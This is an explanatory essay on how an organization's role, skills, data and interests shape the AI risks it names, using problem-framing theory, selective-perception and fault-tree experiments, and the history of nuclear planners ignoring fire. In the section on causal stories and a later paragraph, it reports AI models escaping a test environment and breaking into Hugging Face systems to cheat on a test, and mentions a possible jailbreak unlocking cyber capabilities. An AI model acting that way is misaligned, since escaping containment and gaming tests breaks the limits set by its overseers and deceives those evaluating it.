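# How an organization's position shapes which AI risks it names

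## What does it mean to define an AI risk from a position?

Companies that build AI, governments that regulate it and researchers who study it publish accounts of its dangers that differ even when they concern the same system. Some of the differences are factual disputes. Others come from an organization's *position*, meaning its role, duties, skills, data and interests, which together determine what its staff can see and what others ask them to fix.

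Four organizations could each name a different risk from the same chatbot, one that millions of people use. Its developer may say that a novice will use it to make a biological weapon. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests its models for this danger under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A security agency will think of an adversary using the chatbot to attack computer networks. US officials reasoned similarly in June 2026, when an export-control directive led the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its new model, Fable 5. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) reports that the officials cited a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could unlock offensive cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic disputed this. A consumer regulator would more likely say that the company misleads customers about what the chatbot can do, or offers it to children for whom it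 is unsafe. An academic might answer, as Domino and Weedon do, that talk about what models can do crowds out the question of what AI is doing to people's rights now and who owes them a remedy.

All four answers can be true at once, but each supports a different next step: testing the model, restricting its export, fining the seller or compensating the user.

A *frontier developer*, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Its *safety framework* is its published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. *CBRN*, a standard category in these frameworks, stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The frameworks are based on *threat models*, which are descriptions of what could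 go wrong, who or what would cause it, the steps involved and the resulting harm. In one of OpenAI's threat models, a model gives someone with only basic technical training much more help than the tools of 2021 offered, that person makes a known biological or chemical agent, and terrorist attacks become more frequent.

### Problems, frames and causes

A *problem definition* is the choice of what is wrong, what caused it and who should act, and it comes before any comparison of solutions. Weiss (1989), in *The powers of problem definition*, calls it a package of ideas that includes, at least implicitly, a theory of how to make things better. Her example is US government forms. For fifty years federal officials needed information and the public resented supplying it, but the definition of the problem changed. From the 1930s until 1974 the prevailing definition favoured the officials. A burden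 was unreasonable only if two agencies asked the same firm or household for the same thing, and the solution was coordination. Under the definition that replaced it after 1974, bureaucrats were at fault because they enjoyed the benefits of information while respondents bore the burden. Complaints that officials had once put down to ignorance of what government needs now counted as evidence. Congress wrote the new definition into the Paperwork Reduction Act in 1980.

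A *frame* is a shared way of representing a situation that makes some features count as the problem and leaves others out. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting certain parts of what one perceives and making them more prominent in a text. In Entman's account, frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a single frame may not do all four. For example, US foreign news during the cold war presented a civil war abroad as the problem, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and suggested American support for the other side as the remedy. Entman argues that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes.

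Psychologists use the word "frame" more narrowly. In an experiment that Entman describes, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent chose the same programme when told that 400 would die. The experimenters supplied the problem and changed only how the outcomes were worded. Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, distinguishes this kind of frame from an *organizational frame*, which concerns how people in an organization select problems and solve them. Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, quotes the definition from Eden's book on why US planners left fire out of their estimates of nuclear damage. It covers what the organization treats as a problem, how its people represent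 that problem, which strategies they use to solve it and what requirements a solution has to meet. In Eden's account, the organization's history and goals determine which experts it recruits.

Defining a problem also requires a story about its cause. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists four kinds, as classified by the political scientist Deborah Stone. In an accidental story, nobody is to blame, as with a hurricane. In an intentional story, someone knowingly did harm, such as a company that put profit ahead of pollution control. In an inadvertent story, a deliberate act had a side effect that nobody foresaw, or bothered to foresee. In a mechanical story, someone acts through a machine or an obedient subordinate.

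Stone's examples of accidents included the weather and machines that run amok. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data that would let them cheat on a test. Domino and Weedon note that the BBC wrote of "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation described several human decisions about design and configuration that contributed to the break-in. In Stone's terms, the break-in is an accident if it is described as a machine out of control, but inadvertent harm that somebody has to answer for if it is described in terms of those decisions.

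The sociologist Joseph Gusfield called the power to get one such story accepted *ownership* of a public problem. In *The Culture of Public Problems*, a 1981 study of drink-driving, he distinguished ownership from causal responsibility (what brought the harm about) and political responsibility (who must do something about it). As the later review *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* recounts, research and policy centred on the "killer drunk" and traced crashes to the motorist's moral failings. A crash also involves a car body, a road and perhaps a bar that can't be reached on foot, but the problem's owners left these out of their account. Domino and Weedon argue similarly that when people locate AI risk inside the model, the job of managing it falls to the labs and to the technical experts who evaluate their systems.

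A definition can also be plainly wrong. Statisticians call a false positive an error of the first kind and a false negative an error of the second. In 1957, the statistician Allyn Kimball used "error of the third kind" for the right answer to the wrong problem. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined the error as the probability that somebody has solved a different problem from the one that needed solving. Mitroff (1998) used the better-known phrase, "solving the wrong problem precisely", in a chapter title of *Smart thinking for crazy times*.

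*Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* (Kilmann and Mitroff, 1979) illustrates the error with an anecdote. Guests at a large hotel complained about long waits for the elevators. An engineer proposed faster elevators or more of them, both very expensive. A psychologist suspected that the guests were bored and proposed mirrors in the hallways. The manager put up the mirrors, and the complaints died away. But the elevators were as slow as before, and guests could still miss trains because of them. Whether the mirrors solved the problem depends on whether the problem was the wait or the complaints.

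The same doubt applies to the words *symptom* and *root cause*. A symptom is a visible effect of a deeper condition, and it comes back in another form if people treat only the symptom. A root cause is a condition whose removal would prevent a whole class of failures, not just the one observed. The term is contentious, partly because every investigator has to stop looking for deeper causes at some point. Kilmann and Mitroff concede that nobody can use a statistic to pick the correct definition of a problem from several candidates, and that people can only estimate subjectively how likely they are to be making a third-kind error, which means solving the wrong problem.

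### Five routes from position to problem

Position can act on a problem definition by at least five routes. They often run together, but they leave different evidence behind.

An organization cannot name a risk that it cannot observe from its position. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that developers of an AI system often lack information about how others will use it. Those who deploy the system may not realize that their use carries risks the developer did not consider. Secrecy also limits what an organization can observe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that the company's threat models for nuclear and radiological risks still need work. If an organization leaves out a risk only because it lacks data, it should add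 the risk once it has the data, so one that has had the data for years and still does not name the risk has some other reason.

**Skill** matters because people's training determines how they interpret facts that are in plain view. Kilmann and Mitroff expect a consultant in group dynamics to blame an organization's inefficiency on bad relationships, a specialist in organization design to blame its structure, and an industrial engineer to blame the flow of materials. They present this as natural and report no test of it. A proper test would give the same file to people with different training but the same stakes and compare their diagnoses. In AI, the decisive skill may be measurement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves its closest tracking for capabilities whose potential for harm the company can measure with an evaluation it builds or adopts. Dangers that its staff cannot yet measure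 well may go on a separate list for research.

An organization may name a problem because it already controls a remedy. Weiss's history gives the example of President Gerald Ford, who wanted to cut regulation but saw many of his proposals blocked by Congress and the independent agencies. The White House had considerable control over paperwork, and Ford's speeches came to include many references to avalanches and mountains of it. In March 1976 he ordered executive agencies to cut their forms by 10 percent, which they did, often by stapling several short forms together into one long one. Timing can show whether a remedy shaped the choice of problem. If an organization starts naming a problem soon after gaining the power to address it, or stops soon after losing that power, and no new facts emerged in between, the remedy probably came first.

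Critics tend to suspect first that an organization names the risks that suit its interests. This influence is the hardest to isolate, because an organization's interests are tied to its data and skills. A software company employs software engineers, reads software logs and sells software fixes, so its skills, data or interests could each explain a list of risks that suits its products. Domino and Weedon argue that company taxonomies of risk serve operational needs, such as complying with regulation, and can also shape which risks the wider society thinks important. Their argument does not establish that any particular company left out a danger because naming it would cost money. Better evidence would be a list that changed when the company's stakes changed but its knowledge did not, as when a new law makes it liable for a harm it already knew about. An internal memo naming a risk missing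 from the public list would be better still. A warning that harms the organization's own interests is evidence that self-interest did not shape its list.

**Accountability.** OpenAI has written two definitions of grave harm for two audiences, which makes the effect of accountability unusually easy to see. In the *Preparedness Framework*, its own policy, severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. The financial thresholds differ by more than a hundredfold. The two documents also cover different categories of risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation, while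 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had said that OpenAI would handle persuasion elsewhere, through rules on how its models behave and limits on their use in political campaigns. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also draws on criminal law to define loss of control, which extends to autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

OpenAI acknowledges that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the legal one. The same company kept both documents in force at once, so differences in data or skill cannot explain much of the gap. The gap may not last, however. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

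### Specialization, distortion and standpoint

A fire brigade that names fire as the danger to a town is doing its job. Its list of dangers is incomplete, but that benefits the town, because firefighters who also studied floods and epidemics would know less about fire. The list misleads only when the town council treats it as complete and builds on the flood plain.

An organization's list of risks can be partial without being distorted. It also matters whether the organization says what it left out and whether anyone else covers it. OpenAI does explain what it left out on grounds of severity. A footnote in its *Preparedness Framework* says that the company set a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work addresses many less severe harms. No single organization can ensure that the risks it omits are covered, because that depends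 on what others do. The independent investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, put governance out of scope. That is a sensible limit for technical investigators, and it does no harm provided another body takes up governance.

An organization's specialization can affect how it defines "risk". In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Leone de Castris finds two families of definition in the standards. In one, which includes the international ISO standards on AI management, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives. In the other, which includes the EU's AI Act, it is the probability and severity of harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A system that works as its makers intended and earns money, but leaves some users addicted, is a risk from the start under the EU definition. A company that counts only threats to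 its own objectives may not recognize that risk until it faces lawsuits. Leone de Castris puts NIST in the organizational family, but NIST's text also covers harm to individuals, communities and the environment, so the division is not exact.

Standpoint theory, which feminist scholars such as Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins developed from the 1980s onwards, holds that a position can also reveal what people in other positions miss. Its proponents argue that people with little power must understand both their own circumstances and the people who hold power over them, while the powerful can get by without understanding those below them. Collins wrote about Black women who worked as domestic servants in white households and saw those families from the inside without belonging to them. Standpoint theorists think people gain such insight by reflecting on their position,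 usually with others who share it, rather than automatically by occupying it. Harding added that research that starts from the lives of marginalized people can be more objective than research that aims at neutrality, because it exposes assumptions that everyone in the dominant group shares and so nobody in it questions.

Critics reply that if every view is partial, there is no neutral way to rank one above another, and that people in the same position often disagree. These objections count against treating any group's view as better on every question. They count much less against the limited claim that people in one position reported a particular hazard earlier, or described it more accurately, than people elsewhere, because that claim can be checked. For a chatbot, the evidence could favour users and their families, who see what happens after the conversation ends. In a related point, NIST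 warns that the communities an AI system may harm are not always its direct users.

A lab's position could also help it see risks. In May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that an agent from the Hugging Face experiment was reaching the internet, while the public did not know about the experiment. Harding would probably not call a frontier developer marginal, and privileged access differs from a standpoint in her sense. But the team's position let it see a danger early, and the company's interest in how people describe that danger does not make the observation false.

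## Do people in different positions see different problems in the same facts?

Comparing organizations' published lists of dangers can't separate the effects of data, skills and interests, but an experimenter can at least hold the facts fixed by giving everyone the same document. Management researchers began doing this with executives in the 1950s. Psychologists later ran a related experiment with students and mechanics about a car that won't start.

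### Executives and a steel company

DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon's short 1958 paper, *Selective Perception*, describes the most famous of these experiments, which is also one of the smallest. The subjects were 23 executives from one large manufacturing company, all on a company training course. Each read the same long business case about a firm that made steel tubes. The case gave plenty of facts and very little evaluation. Before the class discussed it, the executives wrote down what they considered the firm's most important problem, the one a new president should deal with first.

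Five of the six sales executives (83 percent) named sales, but only five of the other 17 did (29 percent). Four of the five production executives (80 percent) wrote that the firm needed to clarify its organization, compared with four of the other 18 (22 percent). That answer also reflected their department, because the main factory issue in the case was confusion over how the factory manager, the metallurgist and the president should work together. The three people who named human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department.

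Three of the four accountants named sales, which doesn't fit the theory well. Dearborn and Simon explained that these three analysed product profitability and dealt closely with the sales department. That may well be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the answers. At least one textbook omits this complication. OpenStax's *Barriers to Accurate Social Perception* describes accountants as being as preoccupied with their own specialty as production and sales managers are.

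The result is also sensitive to a single answer. If department made no difference, the chance that at least five of the ten "sales" answers would come from the six sales executives is about 3 in 100. If one of those five had written something else, the comparable chance, of at least four out of nine, would be about 13 in 100.

The study rules out differences in information and financial incentives as explanations, because everyone had the same data and nobody's bonus depended on what happened to the tube firm. That leaves skill and habit, which the study cannot separate, because a sales executive has both the training and years of being answerable for sales. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, attribute the result to the division of labour. A firm splits up its work so that each person has only a few things to attend to, which also steers what people notice.

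Thirty years later, James Walsh tested the idea with much fuller measures. He recorded managers' entire work histories and their belief structures, the concepts they used to make sense of a business. He then gave them an ill-structured decision and used three measures of how they handled the information. The managers did not show the narrowness that Dearborn and Simon's result had led people to expect.

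Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, replicated both studies and traced their conflicting results to a difference in procedure. Managers perceived more broadly when researchers encouraged them to identify more problems, whereas Dearborn and Simon had asked for only one. An executive who answered "sales" may have noticed other problems and ranked them lower, so the 1958 answers are better evidence of priorities than of perception. Similarly, if a danger is missing from an organization's published short list of top risks, its staff may have overlooked it or ranked it too low to include.

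In the replication, experience still affected which problems managers perceived, but in an unexpected way. Experience in an area more often went with failing to mention a kind of problem than with mentioning it, which Beyer and colleagues call "selective imperception". This is perhaps because people stop counting a difficulty as a problem once they deal with it every day, though the replication did not establish this. The results also count against Walsh's explanation that experience shapes perception by shaping a manager's belief structure. Beyer and colleagues found no sign that belief structure played this intermediate role.

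Outside the classroom, the evidence for departmental vision is weaker still. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, studied top executives in the field and found that experience in a particular function had no effect on which changes they perceived in their organizations' environments. This does not directly contradict Dearborn and Simon, whose subjects held departmental jobs at the time. A chief executive who once ran sales now answers for the whole company, and present duties may matter more than past ones. If so, moving people to a different job should change the problems they name faster than retraining them would, though none of these four studies tested that.

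### A car that won't start

The executives had to name a problem without a list to work from, whereas people who assess technical risks more often start from a list that someone else has drawn up. Engineers, for example, use a *fault tree*, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. Whoever draws the tree decides which branches to include, and their position can influence that decision. How much an omission matters then depends on whether the people who use the tree notice it.

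Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using a tree of reasons why a car fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the study's instructions and figures. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 occasions on which a starting failure delayed a trip by at least a minute, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch had caused. The estimates had to add up to 100.

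Ninety-three students saw the full tree and attributed an average of 7.8 delays out of 100 to "all other problems". They attributed 19.5, 14.4 and 5.1 to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Another 29 students saw a tree without those three branches. They should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", raising its average to 46.8, but they gave it 14.0. A third group of 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and gave "all other problems" an average of 22.7 when it should have been 61.1.

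The instructions had even warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

The branches left on the first pruned tree had accounted for 61.1 delays out of 100 on the full tree. People who ignored the omission completely would scale those branches up to fill the whole 100, giving "all other problems" 7.8 ÷ 0.611, or 12.8. The same arithmetic predicts 43.2 for the battery, which is what the students gave it.

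| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | Allowing for everything missing | Ignoring everything missing | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 9.7 | 21.5 |

The mechanics in the last row had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because on the same pruned tree the mechanics made about a third of the full adjustment for the missing branches, while the students made about 4 percent of it. The size of that gap is uncertain because the groups were small. But the mechanics who saw the pruned tree still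 gave "all other problems" less than half of what the full-tree group's answers implied.

The experiment shows only that people's estimates depended on which tree they saw. It cannot show who was right about cars, because these benchmarks come from other people's opinions rather than repair records.

The full tree also allows a small comparison between mechanics and students. Out of 100 delays, mechanics attributed 41.0 to the battery and 24.8 to the ignition system, while students attributed 26.4 and 14.4. Students attributed 19.3 to the fuel system, about twice the mechanics' 9.6. Mechanics know more about engines, but they also see a different set of failures. A driver who floods the engine, waits a few minutes and drives off has been delayed but has no reason to visit a garage. If such cases explain part of the difference, the students were better placed to count at least one kind of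 fault.

A second study repeated the main result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. So an incomplete list can make the whole system look safer, as well as shift attention towards the causes it names.

### Why splitting a branch makes it look bigger

The 1978 experiment varied the layout of the tree as well as its completeness. When the researchers presented one branch as two, people gave the pair more weight than they had given the single branch, even though the causes were the same.

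Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description, or hypothesis, calls up a certain amount of supporting evidence in a person's mind. If *s*(A) is the support for hypothesis A and *s*(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

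P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

"Death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" refer to the same event, but the longer description reminds people of cases that the shorter one does not. If A splits into A₁ and A₂, the theory holds that

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁ or A₂) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "ignition fault" has a support of 2 and all other causes together have 8. The judged probability of an ignition fault is then 2/10, or 20 percent. If that heading is split into "spark plugs" and "ignition wiring", each with a support of 1.5, their combined probability is 3/11, or about 27 percent, although nothing about the car has changed.

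Pruning works the same way in reverse, because deleting the ignition branch packs spark plugs and wiring into "all other problems", a heading that brings hardly anything to mind. The theory fits less well with a 1978 finding that adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, since more detail should call up more support.

If the finding about cars extends to AI, a list of AI risks that gives each kind of CBRN weapon its own line, but puts every harm to ordinary users under one heading, would tend to make weapons look like the larger share of the danger. The effect could be stronger for AI, because Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of people's estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by more when they estimate probabilities than when they estimate frequencies. Participants in the car experiment estimated frequencies, but AI risk assessors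 often have no frequencies to estimate.

### What keeps the missing causes out of mind

People might fail to allow for a missing branch for different reasons, and what would help depends on the reason. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

The simplest explanation is *availability*, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Without a branch labelled "ignition", few people think of ignition faults. Another possibility is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone might think of a bad spark plug but file it under "other engine problems", so the missing probability would have moved to a neighbouring branch without anyone forgetting the cause. The most charitable explanation is credibility. Participants may assume that a competent person drew the tree and included anything important, so whatever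 remains must be minor.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was. They also observed separately which causes people could generate and how they sorted causes into categories. Biased availability was a broad threat to the estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem when the tree's designers could not eliminate it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like.

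The credibility result may not apply to official documents. A cover story in a psychology experiment has far less authority than a risk framework from a government agency or the company that built the system. Readers of such a framework may well take the omission of a danger as a judgment that it is small.

Availability also links these experiments to position, because a person's work supplies the examples that come to mind. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that flood plain residents were "very much prisoners of their experience". The residents seemed not to worry about losses greater than those recent floods had caused.

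Newspaper readers also get a selective set of examples. In studies that Slovic and colleagues describe, college students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occurred. They rated homicide about as common as stroke, which killed roughly 11 times as many people. Two newspapers on opposite US coasts had run about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The correlation between participants' estimates and the deaths reported in the newspapers was about 0.70. With the true death rates held constant, it was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and colleagues caution that the influence could run either way, since editors also print what readers already care about. A team that spends its days on security incidents sees a similarly lopsided sample and has less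 reason to suspect it.

### Does expertise help?

The mechanics' results suggest that knowing more about a subject helps somewhat, and later work supports this. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) describes four experiments using lists of faults with some items removed. In the first, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they still did not fully account for the missing items.

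Managers make the same mistake in their own line of work. In a 1988 study, Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo removed causes of a business failure from the tree and found that hospitality managers underestimated the "other" category. Having people extend the tree with more causes of their own reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

In the second experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who generated more reasons for a fault gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. Thinking of many reasons felt hard, and they seemed to take the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. In the last two experiments, people who knew little about the subject judged by how easily reasons came to mind, while people who knew more judged by the reasons they had recalled. So asking for a long list should work better with specialists than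 with novices, who may run out of ideas after a few items and conclude that the original list was nearly complete.

In *Decision Making*, a chapter written for the planners of a space station, Fischhoff notes that there are far fewer studies of experts working in their own field than one would like. The existing studies suggest to him that experts think like everyone else unless they have had the conditions for learning judgment as a skill, such as prompt and unambiguous feedback. Mechanics get that feedback because they can see right after a repair whether the car starts.

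Engineers who predict rare failures seldom do. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. The test measured overconfidence, not omission, but the engineers were respected and working in their own field. Anyone who estimates whether an AI model could help a terrorist kill thousands is in a position more like the engineers' than the mechanics'.

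### From individuals to organizations

These experiments tested individuals, most of whom worked alone on a task that took one sitting. An organization has reviewers, several departments and months to notice a gap. Fischhoff thinks a group can make such problems better or worse, depending on how carefully members examine one another's judgments, how independent their perspectives are, and whether the organization rewards good decisions or rewards posturing and the repetition of shared misconceptions. A company that employed the sales, production and accounting executives from the 1958 study could get a fuller list than any of them would write alone. But if it let the sales director write the list and asked the others to comment on it, they would be in the position of the students with the pruned tree.

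The fault-tree result is better supported than the finding that a person's department determines which problem they name. The department finding comes from 23 people, and the effect shrank or vanished when researchers changed the question or studied people in the field. Students, mechanics and managers all neglected the branches missing from a fault tree. Fischhoff adds that laboratory biases of this kind usually persist despite higher stakes, clearer instructions and better-educated subjects. The organization that writes the first list may therefore have more influence over what others worry about than any specialist who reads the list later.

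None of these experiments involved AI, and a car is in some ways an easy case because its parts are well known and people have a century of experience with cars that won't start. But the design could easily be adapted to AI. Researchers could give some safety staff, regulators and users a full list of harms from a chatbot, and give others a list with several categories removed. Both groups would then divide 100 serious incidents among the categories on their list, including "all other harms". Nobody would need to know the true rate of any harm, because the test compares the two groups' answers. Running it separately for each profession would show which missing categories each one overlooks.

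## How did nuclear planners leave fire out of their damage estimates?

According to the sociologist Lynn Eden, US nuclear war planners left fire out of their damage estimates for half a century. Like the students and mechanics in the experiment, they overlooked a missing branch. Eden's 2004 book *Whole World on Fire* asks why they could predict how far a nuclear explosion would knock buildings down but didn't predict how far it would burn them, even though they knew that fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima.

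A nuclear explosion produces a blast wave of compressed air, which engineers measure by its *overpressure*, the pressure above normal atmospheric pressure. It also gives off enough heat and light to ignite paper, wood and furniture a long way off. When many fires start almost at once, they can merge into a *mass fire*, or firestorm. Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents, summarizes the result as a mass fire that would cover 40 to 65 square miles within tens of minutes, considerably more than the area the blast would wreck.

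### From precision bombing to blast tables

Eden's explanation starts before the atomic bomb, with American airmen in the 1930s who preferred precise attacks on important industrial targets. Weick (2005), in a review of *Whole World on Fire*, lists the influences behind this preference. The army prized marksmanship, coastal defence required bombers to hit ships, many people opposed bombing civilians, and scientific management had drawn attention to industry. The Americans mostly chose high explosives. The British came to prefer bombing whole cities at night, when their aircraft were safer, and Spinardi (2005) notes that they soon saw the value of incendiary bombs for this.

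An air force that wants to destroy a particular factory needs structural engineers to work out what will bring down its walls. Harold Brode, a physicist who studied nuclear blast for decades, recalled in a letter to *Physics Today* (printed alongside one by Lewis, 2005) that civil engineers played important roles in the early targeting methods, but no comparable experts on fire took part. Brode also found that some of the Americans who surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki were annoyed because fire damage made blast damage harder to assess.

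*Book Review on Fire* (2005) describes how engineers in the nuclear tests of the 1950s kept experiments on ignition separate from those on blast so that the two effects would not interact. Its author, John Lewis, attended his first test in 1951 and later planned several. Most of the test structures were theoretical models, not copies of Japanese buildings. As test results replaced the Japanese data, the fire damage recorded in Japan came to matter less. Before a test in Nevada in March 1953, the testers made one house highly fire-resistant to measure what blast did to it. Cunningham (2005), in another review of Eden's book, quotes the physicist Theodore Postol's exasperated remark that everything had burned down while the testers worried about whether a nail had come out of a wall.

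Separating two effects is good experimental practice, and it helped the planners estimate blast damage. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts were rating different kinds of structure with *vulnerability numbers*, which helped them predict this damage with considerable accuracy. The ratings stayed in use longer than the doctrine behind them. Spinardi points out that the Strategic Air Command, which would have flown the missions, was mainly preparing to level cities in the early postwar years. But it relied on an intelligence division that rated targets only by their resistance to blast.

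Hydrogen bombs made the omission more serious because the reach of heat grows faster than the reach of blast as a weapon's explosive power, or yield, increases. The distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of yield. The distance at which heat reaches a given intensity would grow with the square root if the air absorbed none of it, so a weapon 1,000 times as powerful would extend the blast about 10 times as far and the heat about 32 times as far. Absorption narrows that gap without eliminating it. According to Weick, the analysts mainly adjusted their existing vulnerability numbers for the new weapons.

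### How fire became "unpredictable"

The planners had some research on fire. Spinardi describes one significant early study, which failed to distinguish between fires that spread from a few starting points and mass fires, which start nearly everywhere at once. The study produced no way to predict fire damage, and planners took this to mean that nobody could predict it.

Because fire seemed too unpredictable to study, research money went elsewhere, and fire remained unpredictable. Weick calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Each decision looked reasonable at the time. A planner with a reliable table for blast and none for fire would have been rash to guess at fire damage, and an official with a limited budget could expect more from improving the blast table than from starting one for fire. Over the years, the gap in knowledge came to look like evidence that fire was inherently less predictable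 than blast. An AI company could end up in the same loop if it tracks most closely the dangers it can already measure and spends most of its research money on measuring them better.

People outside the planning staff objected. In 1952, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates, White House science adviser George Kistiakowsky and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that the first unified US nuclear war plan, from 1960, neglected fire. Burke had opposed the new planning staff as an Air Force power play, so the Navy had its own reasons to find fault with the plan. But Kistiakowsky and Gates, who had no stake in that quarrel, made the same point about fire.

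The planning staff answered in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur", and cited Nagasaki as a case where none had. Eden, following Postol, argues that Nagasaki did suffer a mass fire, in a sloping valley that acted like a fireplace and its flue.

Other parts of the government were paying for fire research. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of the two researchers' papers, lists meetings that the Office of Civil Defense held for its fire-research contractors in 1967 and 1970. The office was responsible for protecting Americans, and its contractors worked on shelters, rescue, firefighting, the spread of fire and firestorms. This research did not overturn the planners' view. In 1979 *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, stated that researchers had studied mass fires intensely but still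 had "no basis for estimating" their probability. So people outside the Air Force also believed that fire was unpredictable. CISAC, Eden's research centre at Stanford University, acknowledges in its summary of her book *Whole World on Fire* that experts outside the military reinforced the imbalance.

### The size and cost of the error

A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which Burr cites from Eden's book, estimated that fire would cause damage out to two to five times the radius of blast damage. Because area grows with the square of the radius, that means 4 to 25 times the area. Eden also gave a "very conservative estimate" that mass fire doubles the damage, which would require a radius only about 1.4 times as large. No single multiplier fits every target, because the ratio depends on the weapon's yield, the height of the explosion and how much blast damage counts as destruction.

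Planners who leave out fire may assign more weapons to a target than they need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan requires a 90 percent chance of destroying a factory, and that one warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying it by blast. If their failures were independent, two warheads would both fail only 9 percent of the time, so the planner assigns two. If fire raised the chance for a single warhead to 90 percent, one would be enough. In November 1960, Gates's military assistant wrote to the head of the Strategic Air Command that counting only blast might be inflating weapons requirements unrealistically.

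Eden concludes that the United States built far more warheads than its war plans needed. The evidence that it built too many is stronger than the evidence for how large the excess was. Burke and Kistiakowsky also complained that the plan demanded too much damage. Burke noted that, under the plan's standard, facilities at Hiroshima that could no longer operate at all would not have counted as destroyed. That standard would have kept warhead requirements high even if planners had counted fire, and fire would have made little difference for targets such as missiles in hardened silos.

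Leaving out fire also affected what political leaders knew. In 1957, a State Department adviser briefed Secretary of State John Foster Dulles on what US strikes would do to the Soviet Union. The adviser measured the devastation by blast and put Russian casualties in the tens of millions. Burr points out that including fire would have raised the figure. Ignoring fire is a cautious choice for a planner who must make sure a target is destroyed, but it leads anyone trying to limit civilian deaths to underestimate them.

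### How fire nearly entered the plans

Brode turned to the problem in the late 1970s and worked on it through the 1980s under contract to the Defense Nuclear Agency. He argued that a mass fire largely creates its own environment, so outside conditions such as the weather matter much less than earlier researchers had thought. The model covered fires started by heat, fires started by blast (from broken gas lines, for example) and fires that spread from others. In 1983 Brode and Richard Small wrote that predictions of fire damage could be as reliable as those of blast damage.

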